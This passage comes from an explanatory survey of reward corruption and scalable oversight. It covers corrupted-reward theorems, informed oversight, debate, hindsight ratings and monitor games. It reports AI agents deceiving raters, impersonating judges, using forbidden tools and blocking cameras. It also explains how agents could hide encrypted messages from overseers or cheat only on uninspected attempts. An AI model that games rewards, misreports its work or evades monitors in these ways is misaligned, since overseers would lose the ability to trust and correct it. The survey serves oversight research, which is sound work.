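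Let M and m be the most and least true reward that any policy could collect in the original world. The most any policy could collect in the mirror world is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Choosing the original world to be the one where M − m is largest completes the proof.

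Suppose the robot has ten steps and can spend each one in the shower or baking a cake. It observes a reward of 1 for the shower and 0.8 for baking.

| Policy | True reward in the original world | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|
| Shower ten times | 0 | 10 |
| Bake ten times | 8 | 2 |

In the original world, the shower is worthless and the reading for baking is correct. In the mirror world, the shower really is worth 1, while baking is worth 0.2 and a fault inflates its reading to 0.8. Always baking gives a regret of 0 in the original world and 8 in the mirror world, and always showering gives the reverse. Splitting the time equally gives a regret of 4 in both, half the maximum, and no policy can guarantee less.

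Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no real connection to the true one. The theorem is also about the worst case, and an engineer can reasonably ignore a world as far-fetched as one in which the cake readings are upside down. But the engineer's reasons come from knowing about sensors and cakes, and the robot could not have learned those reasons from its rewards.

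### What the usual checks can show

Accuracy on held-back labels ranks the two hypotheses in the wrong order because it compares the model's predictions with the labels rather than with the food. On 1,000 fresh labels with the same 2% of mistakes, a model that is always right about the food scores 98%, while a model that also predicts the wax-fruit mistakes scores 100%. The test can still distinguish a model that has learned something that carries over to new labels from one that has only memorised the old ones.

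*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) argues that even random errors that occur at the same rate on every example can keep a learner from finding the best guess if it does not know how common the errors are. For example, blue and white containers might be equally common, with 30% of all containers holding food. The person presses for 45% of the blue ones and 15% of the white ones. If the person never errs, 45% of the blue containers hold food, and "no food" is the better guess for a blue one. But the presses would be the same if 55% of the blue containers and 5% of the white ones held food, and the person missed 28% of the food and pressed by mistake for 12% of the empty containers. "Food" would then be the better guess for a blue one.

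Having several people label the same objects can reveal some of this noise. If two raters each slip independently on 5% of objects, they agree about 90.5% of the time, so much lower agreement suggests careless work or confusing objects. High agreement shows only that the labels are repeatable. If both raters mistake wax fruit for real fruit, they still agree on the wax fruit about 90.5% of the time, even though most of those labels are wrong.

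Adding more raters can help. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, study when the error rates can be worked out without knowing any true answers, including when the rates vary from example to example. In the simplest case, each kind of object has three unknowns: the share that is really food, how often raters miss food, and how often they press for something else. One rater gives one number, the rate of presses. A second rater adds how often both press, which is still only two numbers for three unknowns, and *InstanT* (2023) includes a short proof that two labels per example are not enough. A third rater adds how often all three press, and Liu and colleagues show that three labels are necessary and sufficient.

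The method requires raters' errors to be independent of one another given the true answer. Wax fruit violates this condition because raters who judge by appearance tend to make the same mistake about it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 objects look like food, including 20 made of wax, and raters judge by appearance but misjudge it 5% of the time. Their answers are independent given what each object looks like, so the method finds a hidden category that contains half the objects and that raters identify with 95% accuracy. That category is "looks like food", and it includes all 20 wax pieces. Using 300 raters would produce the same result more precisely.

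Shared biases can sometimes be detected. *Influence functions* estimate how much a model's performance would change if a particular training example counted for more or less. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that they can detect complex labeller biases in preference data and can help guide non-expert labellers towards experts' judgements. However, the method needs reference labels to measure performance against. If experts supply these, they add knowledge that the original labels lack. If the reference labels have the same bias as the rest, a label that follows the bias appears to improve the model.

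The remaining common check is to stage fakes. An engineer who puts a wax pear in the room knows that it is wax, so comparing the rater's answers with that fact shows how often this fake works. Agreement between raters cannot show this. Training on the pear with the label "not food" also rules out hypotheses that count it as food, but training on it with the fooled rater's label teaches the model to count wax pears as food. Even with correct labels, staged fakes test only tricks that somebody thought of. Those labels also all fit the hypothesis "what a person who knew how the scene was staged would label as food", so they cannot rule it out.

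### Letting the learner ask or experiment

A learner could also be an *active learner*, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks for the labels that would distinguish between them. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a US army network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to sort the pictures by brightness. An active learner could have requested a label for a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and that one label would have ruled out the brightness hypothesis.

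To separate the world hypothesis from the labelling hypothesis, the learner needs an object on which they disagree, such as the wax pear. When the learner asks about the pear, the person answers "food". A learner that drops any hypothesis after one wrong prediction would then drop the world hypothesis.

Taylor and colleagues also describe a more cautious method called *KWIK learning*, for "knows what it knows". The learner classifies an object only when all its plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a human. It would therefore stop at the wax pear, so a learner can sometimes discover that its labels are ambiguous even if it cannot resolve the ambiguity. The method's guarantees require one of the learner's hypotheses to give accurate probabilities for the answers it receives. If the same person always answers, that hypothesis is the labelling hypothesis.

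An agent that can act could run the experiment itself. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To test which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the hypothesis that reward follows the box but is consistent with reward following the camera.

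In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. They conclude that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because something about the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. The argument assumes that the agent is willing to test both possibilities, which it might not be if the test risked much reward. It also assumes that the agent has no strong prior conviction about which possibility is right, but engineers might be able to supply one.

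### Assumptions that can break the tie

Engineers can start by creating some states that are known to be free of corruption. Everitt and colleagues consider such states, for example a laboratory where the designers have checked everything. For food, this might be a room where someone cuts open and tastes every object before labelling it. The labels from that room are trustworthy. But in the basic model, observing a state gives information only about that state's reward, so these labels give no information about the kitchen next door without a further assumption linking the two rooms.

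Another option is to assume a limit on the size of the corruption. If observed and true rewards never differ by more than some small ε, an agent that maximises observed reward loses at most 2ε per step. But Everitt and colleagues point out that all their examples violate this assumption. The robot in the shower, for instance, observes full reward for something worth nothing. They instead limit the number of corrupt states, which is more realistic but much less informative. For example, if two states have observed rewards of 0 and 1 and at most one state is corrupt, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, so the limit excludes only 1 and 0.

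Everitt and colleagues' second theorem shows that an agent can still do badly when there are safe states and a limit on corrupt ones. This holds even if the agent can reach every state and stay there, and many states have high rewards. They consider one agent that maximises observed reward and another that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. Suppose the second agent has explored six risky states, with rewards from 1/6 to 1, and settled on a favourite. It would have made the same observations if the favourite were worth 1/6 and the state that looked worst were worth 1, with only those two corrupt. In that case, it stays with its favourite forever and loses 5/6 of a point at every step. The agent that maximises observed reward can lose as much. The safe states do not help because their rewards are all low and they give no information about the other states.

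Independent evidence can succeed where these assumptions fail, if it concerns the same fact and is not wrong in the same cases as the labeller. Examples include a chemical test of the pear and other audits against the true outcome. Decoupled feedback, which concerns a state other than the agent's current one, has a similar purpose. Demski suggests asking people to classify made-up examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is evaluating bridges. In such a world, something can be a bridge without any human labelling it as one. The system would have to describe the imaginary world in a way people could understand, which Demski regards as a large problem. The answers would also still be labels, so the system could learn to predict what people say about such descriptions rather than which things are bridges.

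The last resort is a prior, a view held before seeing the data about which hypotheses are likely. The obvious choice is to favour simpler hypotheses, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows the limits of simplicity in a closely related problem. The problem is to infer what a person wants from what they do, without assuming that they act rationally. An explanation then needs two parts, a reward function that describes what the person wants and a *planner* that describes how those wants turn into actions. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

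Choosing the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal what they want. Two very short explanations are that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, and that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the person's wants and their way of making decisions also leaves the length of the right explanation almost unchanged. Someone who wants food and presses the button sensibly behaves just like someone who hates food and gets every decision backwards. These results depend on the language used to measure length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right explanation is much longer than the shortest ones, and they support this with informal arguments. Pressing a button to give a label is also behaviour, so labels have the same problem.

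Still, people regularly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. One would be that a person who pressed the button for a wax pear wanted a real pear and made a mistake.

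## First view: show the labeller more

On the first view, labels go wrong because the labeller knows less than the agent about what the agent did, so the solution is to give the labeller the missing knowledge. Similarly, a person might mistake a wax pear for food because they have not bitten into it.

The software assistant example is the strongest support for this view. Suppose the assistant can no longer discard error messages, because a separate program records them and shows them to the labeller. The labeller then values each option at its true return, and so prefers logging errors. When CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the labeller prefers stopping, a result that making the labeller more suspicious could not produce. The assistant can also install NumPy quietly, because the labeller can see that it worked.

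More information helps the labeller, even if it is incomplete, whenever it reduces their error enough that a worse policy no longer looks better. It also reduces the number of predictable mistakes that favour the labelling hypothesis. Engineers can provide this information without understanding how the agent works internally.

### Why a cleverer overseer is not enough

Paul Christiano posed the problem of how to supply this knowledge, known as *informed oversight*. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives a short formal statement of it. An agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B, who may be smarter than A, gives A a reward B(y). B cares about a utility U(y) but may be unable to work it out from y. B wants to give rewards that lead A to do its best to maximise U.

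The rewards work if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict which way B's errors go. If A expects U(y) − B(y) to be zero for every y, the output with the highest reward is also the one that A expects to have the highest utility. Even if B is smarter than A, its estimate may not be efficient, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had.

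Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learns to write original novels. Even a system much less intelligent than its human overseer could copy a novel and change the wording by some simple scheme, so that a text search would miss the copying. A person with both books side by side would see it easily, but would first have to find the copied book, while the system already has the information about which book it is.

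In their other, harder example, A produces pictures of cats, and B has to make sure that A isn't sending messages to a third party, C, in the lowest-order bits of the image. These bits have no visible effect and should be random. A and B both know C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, but only C has the private key needed to read one. An encrypted message looks just like random bits, so B has to give a clean picture and one with a message the same score, however intelligent B is.

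In some problems of this kind, A can simply show B more. If A outputs part of a solution to a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, B may be unable to tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution, but A can prove that it does by showing the rest. A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same article, points out that this doesn't work for the cat pictures. The hidden message can be a short proof that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is good. The overseer therefore needs a way to obtain arguments against the agent's output, which the agent has no incentive to supply.

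### More sensors and more time

The simplest remedy is to give the labeller more information. OpenAI's engineers drew white lines to help raters judge the robot hand's depth, and a second camera would have served the same purpose. In the sandwich example, a chemical sensor would expose an object that has the look and weight of food but isn't food.

Extra sensors give strong protection against an agent that learns by trial and error, because it has to stumble on the tricks for fooling all of them at once. An agent that can plan doesn't have to find those tricks by chance. Each new sensor adds a condition that a fake has to meet, but an agent that fools every sensor still earns full reward. Taylor and colleagues think ever more elaborate sensors are unlikely to scale to highly capable systems.

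Giving the labeller extra time has a similar limit, which average catch rates hide. Suppose there are 1,000 ways for an assistant to do bad work that looks good at first glance, and a careful review catches 990 of them, or 99% of bad work chosen at random. Training then makes the other ten more common because they still get good labels, so the reviewer's catch rate on this agent's bad work falls towards zero. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the concern that optimisation concentrates the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. These mistakes may also be unlike human ones, which makes a reviewer's experience less useful for spotting them.

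The review may still have been worthwhile. If the ten remaining tricks are harder to find or carry out than honest work, the agent may never learn them in training.

### A few costly labels among many cheap ones

Inspecting every attempt thoroughly is usually too expensive. If a glance costs 10 cents and a full inspection costs $10, labelling 10,000 attempts costs $1,000 with glances and $100,000 with full inspections. Glancing at every attempt and fully inspecting a random 1% costs $2,000.

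An engineer can fit the reward model to both kinds of label, but the result depends on the model's inputs. If it receives only the camera image, a real sandwich and a perfect fake get the same score. If inspectors find that 60% of such objects are real, each one scores 0.6, and a fake still scores higher than an empty room. If the reward model also receives a record of the agent's movements, it can learn that objects tend to fail inspection when the agent has visited the cupboard with the modelling clay. The inspectors' labels then make scores more accurate for attempts that nobody inspected. Inspections have to continue, though, because the agent may start fetching its clay from somewhere else.

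The engineer can also use the inspections to correct the reward directly. Write c for the cheap label, e for the expensive one and q for the fraction of attempts inspected at random. The agent receives c on an ordinary attempt and c + (e − c)/q on an inspected one, which averages out to

c + q × (e − c)/q = e.

On average, the agent therefore earns what it would have earned if someone had inspected every attempt. With q = 1%, a fake that earns 1 at a glance and 0 on inspection gets a reward of 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −99 in the other, which averages to zero. The agent can defeat this scheme if it can tell which attempts will be inspected, by behaving well on those and cheating on the rest, or if it can produce a fake that fools the inspector.

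### Punishing what the overseer rarely catches

The same arithmetic governs punishment. Suppose cheating gains 1 and the overseer catches 1% of it, replacing the gain with a penalty P. The expected reward for cheating is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P,

which is negative only if P exceeds 99. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, builds a scheme on this idea. The overseer needs a test that catches forbidden actions with some probability above zero, and sets a penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must increase "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

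For plagiarism, the overseer draws a few books from the library at random and compares them with the agent's work. If the library has 10,000 books and the overseer draws ten each time, the source appears in one draw in a thousand, so the penalty has to exceed 999. In principle, this method works even for the cat pictures, since B could guess C's private key. If the key has 256 random bits, a guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts, so the penalty would have to exceed 10⁷⁷.

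An agent also learns slowly from rare penalties. With a penalty of 100, the average reward for cheating is −0.01, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 10. It takes about 4 million cheating attempts before the average is two standard errors below zero, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. A penalty of 199 lowers the average to −1 and the number of attempts to about 1,600. Raising the penalty further helps less and less, because the standard deviation grows as the average falls.

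| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Cheating attempts needed, even with an enormous penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 36 |
| 1% | 99 | about 400 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 4,000 |

In the meantime, an agent that learns by trial and error can wrongly learn that cheating is worthwhile, because it learns only from the penalties it receives. If each cheating attempt has a 1% chance of detection, the overseer catches nothing in 37% of batches of 100 attempts, and in those batches the agent sees only the gains from cheating. Saunders's scheme assumes an agent that correctly models the modified reward and plans ahead, so it could work out the expected penalty without ever receiving it.

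Large penalties also make false accusations more harmful. If the overseer wrongly accuses honest work 0.5% of the time, an honest agent receives the penalty half as often as a cheating one, and P has to exceed 198 to make cheating the worse choice. If the overseer accuses honest work at the same rate as cheating, no penalty can make cheating the worse choice.

Saunders describes two further side effects in agents that are unsure what counts as forbidden. An agent writing a critical essay might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it could repeat one by accident. Unsure agents would also prefer doubtful actions that the overseer is less likely to catch if they turn out to be forbidden. The overseer could remove this preference by matching the penalty to each action's chance of detection, but seldom knows that chance. Underestimating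 it still deters the agent, because the penalty is then larger than necessary.

### Rating after the consequences are known

Labellers can get some information just by waiting. Someone who has just talked to a shopping assistant can only guess whether the television it recommended has the right screen, and the assistant has influenced that guess, but a week later they know.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two quantities that a rating might express. The *foresight value* is the utility a person expects under their own beliefs at the end of the conversation. The assistant can inflate this value by what it tells them. The *hindsight value* is the utility expected under a model of the world that the conversation does not influence. Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate what happens after the customer decides, and show the rater the outcome before the rating.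 This avoids waiting for real consequences or exposing people to harmful ones.

The test was a shopping task. The assistant sees a table of three products and their features, while the customer sees only part of it. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and buys one product or none. Utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. A large language model stood in for the raters during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, as the assistant claimed features that the products lacked. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

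Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to talk to the finished assistants. The participants rated the assistants on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
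| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, so those ratings alone would not have shown which one was misleading them. The effects of training also carried over to other subjects. Although both assistants were trained only on shopping, the one trained on immediate ratings scored 0.38 on a benchmark of false statements in question answering and the one trained on hindsight scored 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the original model. The study shows that training on hindsight produces an assistant that serves real people better in this setting, but it does not test hindsight ratings from real people as training data.

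Hindsight leaves an agent several openings. It can favour harm that appears after the rating, such as a television that breaks in its second year. It can also exploit outcomes that nobody observes. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would have left no trace. (Approving an action before the agent takes it avoids the wait, but gives up this information altogether.)

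With simulation, the assistant can also learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every cheap television lasts ten years, hindsight ratings will teach the assistant to recommend cheap televisions. This can happen even if, as Liang and colleagues argue, the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors because the simulator doesn't take the assistant's answers as input.

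### A report with the action

Since the agent often knows what the overseer is missing, the overseer could ask it. Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's suggestion that the agent submit a report r along with its action a. If the agent writes a novel, the report could list the books the novel borrows from. The overseer could then compare a few texts instead of searching the whole library.

The agent needs a reason to write an honest report. Christiano proposed rewarding it with the sum of the overseer's rating of the action and a measure of how informative the report is. Saunders argues in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this runs into trouble when a good explanation lowers the rating of the action.

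In a made-up example, an original novel gets a rating of 6 and leaves the agent with nothing to report. A copied novel gets 10 if the agent keeps quiet, and 0 plus a bonus for informativeness if it confesses. If the bonus is below 10, the agent copies and keeps quiet, and if it is above 10, the agent copies and confesses. No bonus, however large, makes the agent write the original novel, because the agent can get the bonus only if it has something to confess. The comment on Arbital's page makes the same objection in general terms, that an agent that chooses both the action and the report will choose actions that give it a lot to report.

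Rewarding a truthful "nothing borrowed" equally would solve this if the overseer could check the claim, but checking it means searching the library again. The cat pictures are no easier to check, because the agent cannot prove that its random bits contain no message. The overseer could supply the random bits and require the agent to use them, but jessicat notes that this trick does not seem to work for very different problems.

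It is also unclear what a report should contain. A list of sources reveals plagiarism but not hidden messages, and Taylor and colleagues see no obvious format open enough to expose an offence that the overseer has not thought of. The overseer could instead demand the agent's entire thought process, which would include everything the agent knew, but the overseer would have to understand how the agent works to read it.

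### Debate between models

Debate rewards a second AI system for finding faults in the agent's work. In the original form, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. If an agent submits a copied novel, its opponent can win by naming the book, and the judge then only has to compare two texts. This gives the judge a short list of places to look, chosen by a system about as capable as the agent.

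Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, much as a chatbot under RLHF presents its own case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. The human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

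*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (it went from 51.3% to 48.8%). When groups of judges combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

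The starting figure is below 50% because about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, so debate corrected misconceptions. But 57.6% is not far above chance. If these verdicts were rewards, the debater with the false statement would still win about 42% of the time. Debate was less reliable for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be random variation.

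*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could already see the whole problem, so the criticism gave it a reason to look again but no hidden evidence. Criticism improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is more valuable for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the agent to produce more of them.

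In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges had checked the solution in 67–82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with one. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. With only five pairings, the explanation remains a hypothesis.

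Better verdicts on fixed answers do not guarantee better training, because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems with known answers, which they withheld from training. The agent was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The agent's reward r was the judge's approval. The same network also played a critic, which received 1 − r.

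Without a critic, the agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The agent's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an automatic answer checker, and it did not collapse afterwards. This stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because engineers without known answers to check against cannot tell when to stop training.

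The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic will exploit the judge unless such limits prevent it. When they weakened the judge further, the critic began inventing quotations from the agent's solution, and letting the agent reply undid some of the damage. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, as most human labelling for RLHF does, led to faster exploitation than showing it one.

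Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. It also removes the critic's reward for finding fault, so the judge may never learn of an error that both models share or that benefits both.

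Any guarantee for such methods depends on how well the judge checks claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each application. Debate also cannot provide knowledge that neither side has. For example, a critic without C's private key is no better than the overseer at finding a message in a cat picture.

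### A monitor that reads the whole record

The last way to inform the labeller is to have another model read everything the agent did and point out what the labeller would want to know. Li and colleagues turn this into a game. The agent produces a full record τ of its actions. The labeller sees only part of it, o, and gives a reward R_obs(o). A monitor reads the full record and writes a critique k, which either describes a deception or reports that there is none. A fixed verifier then gives the critique a score V, which is +c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, such as a false accusation or a missed deception.

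The monitor trains to maximise V, and the agent trains to maximise R_obs(o) − λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the verifier never errs and at least one of the truly best policies, π*, is honest. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game is then honest if each deceptive policy π satisfies

λ × (average best score for exposing π) > Δ(π) − Δ(π*),

where Δ is again the evaluation error. The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains from the rater's ignorance.

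In the CUDA example at 50% suspicion, hiding errors has an evaluation error of 1.5 and logging them has none. An installation fails half the time, so a monitor that exposes every hidden failure scores c/2 on average. With c = 1, the condition requires λ above 3. A λ above 2 would be enough here, because hiding errors looks only 1 point better than logging them. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the true return that the agent loses by deceiving.

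Real verifiers make mistakes, but the proof still holds if the mistakes are small enough. Let ε be the largest amount by which the verifier's average score for any critique can differ from the correct score. The correct score for a right critique is at least c higher than for a wrong critique of the same record. At worst, the verifier scores the right critique ε too low and the wrong one ε too high on average, which leaves a difference of at least c − 2ε. If ε < c/2, the right critique still scores higher on average, and the monitor's best strategy is still to tell the truth. The penalty must also be large enough after allowing for these errors.

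Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, starting from agents that had already learned to deceive. In the role-playing task, the agent plays a professional with a hidden motive or a past mistake, and a user asks about it. In the search task, it answers factual questions and has access to a forbidden tool that contains the answers. In the shopping task, it buys products and has access to two forbidden shortcuts. For search and shopping, the table includes only successes achieved without the forbidden tool or shortcuts. The agent here is Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three models they trained.

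| Training | Deceptive replies in role-playing | Honest success in search | Honest success in shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Task reward and general safety data | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives verdicts | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Agent monitors itself | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that writes critiques | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
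| Monitor that trains along with the agent | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| The same with a weaker monitor | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

The monitor that kept training did best on every task, even when it was a 3-billion-parameter model watching an agent of 8 billion. Its lead over the best alternative averages 39.8 points in shopping across the three agents, but the two smaller agents account for most of that, and for the largest it is 5.4 points. The search and shopping results are the firmer ones, since they come down to whether the agent used a tool. Another language model judged the deception in role-playing, and it agreed with people on 93.3% of 480 samples. (Whether fixed monitors, including lie detectors and monitors of written reasoning, teach agents to evade them is a dispute of its own.)

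The verifier was as important as the theory suggests. It first checks by simple text matching that the evidence quoted in a critique appears in the record, then reasons about whether that evidence supports the accusation. With both steps, the measured error was between 0.18c and 0.49c, depending on the model, and agents almost never used the forbidden tool. The error rose to 1.01c without the text matching and to 1.74c without the reasoning, and in both cases agents used the tool almost every time.

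These measurements are only partly reassuring, because each is twice the larger of the verifier's two average error rates, while the theorem is about the worst case. If the verifier always fails to recognise even one kind of deception, ε is 2c, four times the limit, however good the average is. Training the agent against the verifier amounts to a search for such deceptions. The recommended penalty may also be too small. Li and colleagues recommend any λ above 1 when task rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is enough if every deception leads to a full penalty. With their weakest verifier, the rate of successful exposure was 76%, so deterring a gain of 1 would take a λ above 1.3.

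A monitor may also have a complete record and not understand it. Suppose an agent that guards a computer network has learned that a harmless-looking setting lets attackers in. The setting is in the record, but the monitor cannot cite it as evidence until it also learns what the setting does.

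## Second view: separate the label from the action it judges

On the second view, engineers should change how they collect labels so that an action cannot improve its own label. A labeller can then avoid rewarding a trick even without recognising it.

Separating the label from the action is attractive because, unlike sensors, inspections and monitors, it doesn't require anyone to recognise the trick. If tricks don't increase the agent's reward, it doesn't matter whether anyone has thought of them or how much cleverer the agent is than the labeller.

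### Rating one action at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up reward over time, so an action that gets no reward today can still have the highest total if it raises later ratings. Suppose a household robot works for five days and a person rates each day's work. Honest work gets a rating of 1 each day. If the robot instead spends the first day blocking the camera, it gets 0 that day and 3 on every later day, because the person no longer sees any mistakes. Honest work totals 5 and blocking the camera totals 12, so training favours blocking the camera.

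In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent takes the action it expects the person to rate highest, without adding up future ratings. The rating, called *approval feedback*, already covers the action's long-term consequences, as far as the person can foresee them. On Monday, the robot compares a rating of 1 for honest work with 0 for blocking the camera, and does the work. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that existing algorithms need little change for this. Engineers use approval as the reward and set the weight on future reward to zero.

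Such training is *myopic*, or short-sighted, but the resulting behaviour need not be. A person who wants a cake on Friday will approve of buying flour on Monday, so the robot buys flour. The foresight comes from the person, not from the robot's experience of what led to high ratings.

A myopic robot can still raise its own rating if its action takes effect before the person gives that rating, for example by changing the number on the rating device. One solution is for the robot to describe each action and wait for a rating before acting. This prevents the action from affecting its own rating, but someone has to be available at every step.

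### Letting states report on one another

Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem showing that an agent cannot learn the true rewards if nothing limits how the observed rewards can be corrupted. They attribute part of the problem to the fact that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot in the shower, for example, has only its short-circuited sensor to go by. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can learn about a state from somewhere else, such as by asking a person in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth.

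This can settle the ambiguous case of two states with observed rewards of 0 and 1, where at most one state is corrupt. Suppose the agent receives a report on both states in each state, and both reports give the rewards as 0 and 1. If the true rewards were different, both reports would be wrong and both states would be corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

If the two reports had disagreed, the agent could not have told which was wrong. The general theorem assumes that at most q states are corrupt and that every report from the other states is correct. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can get a report from a state that engineers know to be safe, or reports from more than 2q states of any kind. With more than 2q reports, at most q are wrong and at least q + 1 are right, so the majority is right. When q = 1, reports from three rooms are enough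 to determine the true reward of the shower. The report from the shower is 1 and the reports from the kitchen and the hall are 0, so the true reward is 0.

The agent must also be able to reach every state, so that it can collect the reports. If it can, an agent that treats feedback as evidence and maximises expected true reward eventually gets almost as much true reward per step as the best policy. The same kind of agent can do very badly when the only report on each state comes from that state.

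Everitt and colleagues think two sources of feedback could realistically meet these conditions. One is stories, which can describe almost any situation and are available in many places. The other is careful human evaluation in a laboratory that engineers have checked. Watching a supervisor's actions is less reliable, because an action mainly shows how the supervisor ranks the states within easy reach. If the robot can get information about a state in only one place and misperceives the supervisor there, it can't correct the mistake from what it sees elsewhere.

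The theorem suits faulty sensors, because a short circuit in the shower does not affect feedback given in the kitchen. It does not suit a person who mistakes wax fruit for real fruit, because they make the same mistake in every room and a majority vote would still give the wrong answer. It also does not suit an agent that can spread the corruption. If the robot permanently persuades the person that standing in the shower is valuable, the person will say so in every room. The paper leaves open what happens when the agent's actions can change how feedback becomes corrupt.

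### Choosing at random among good-looking options

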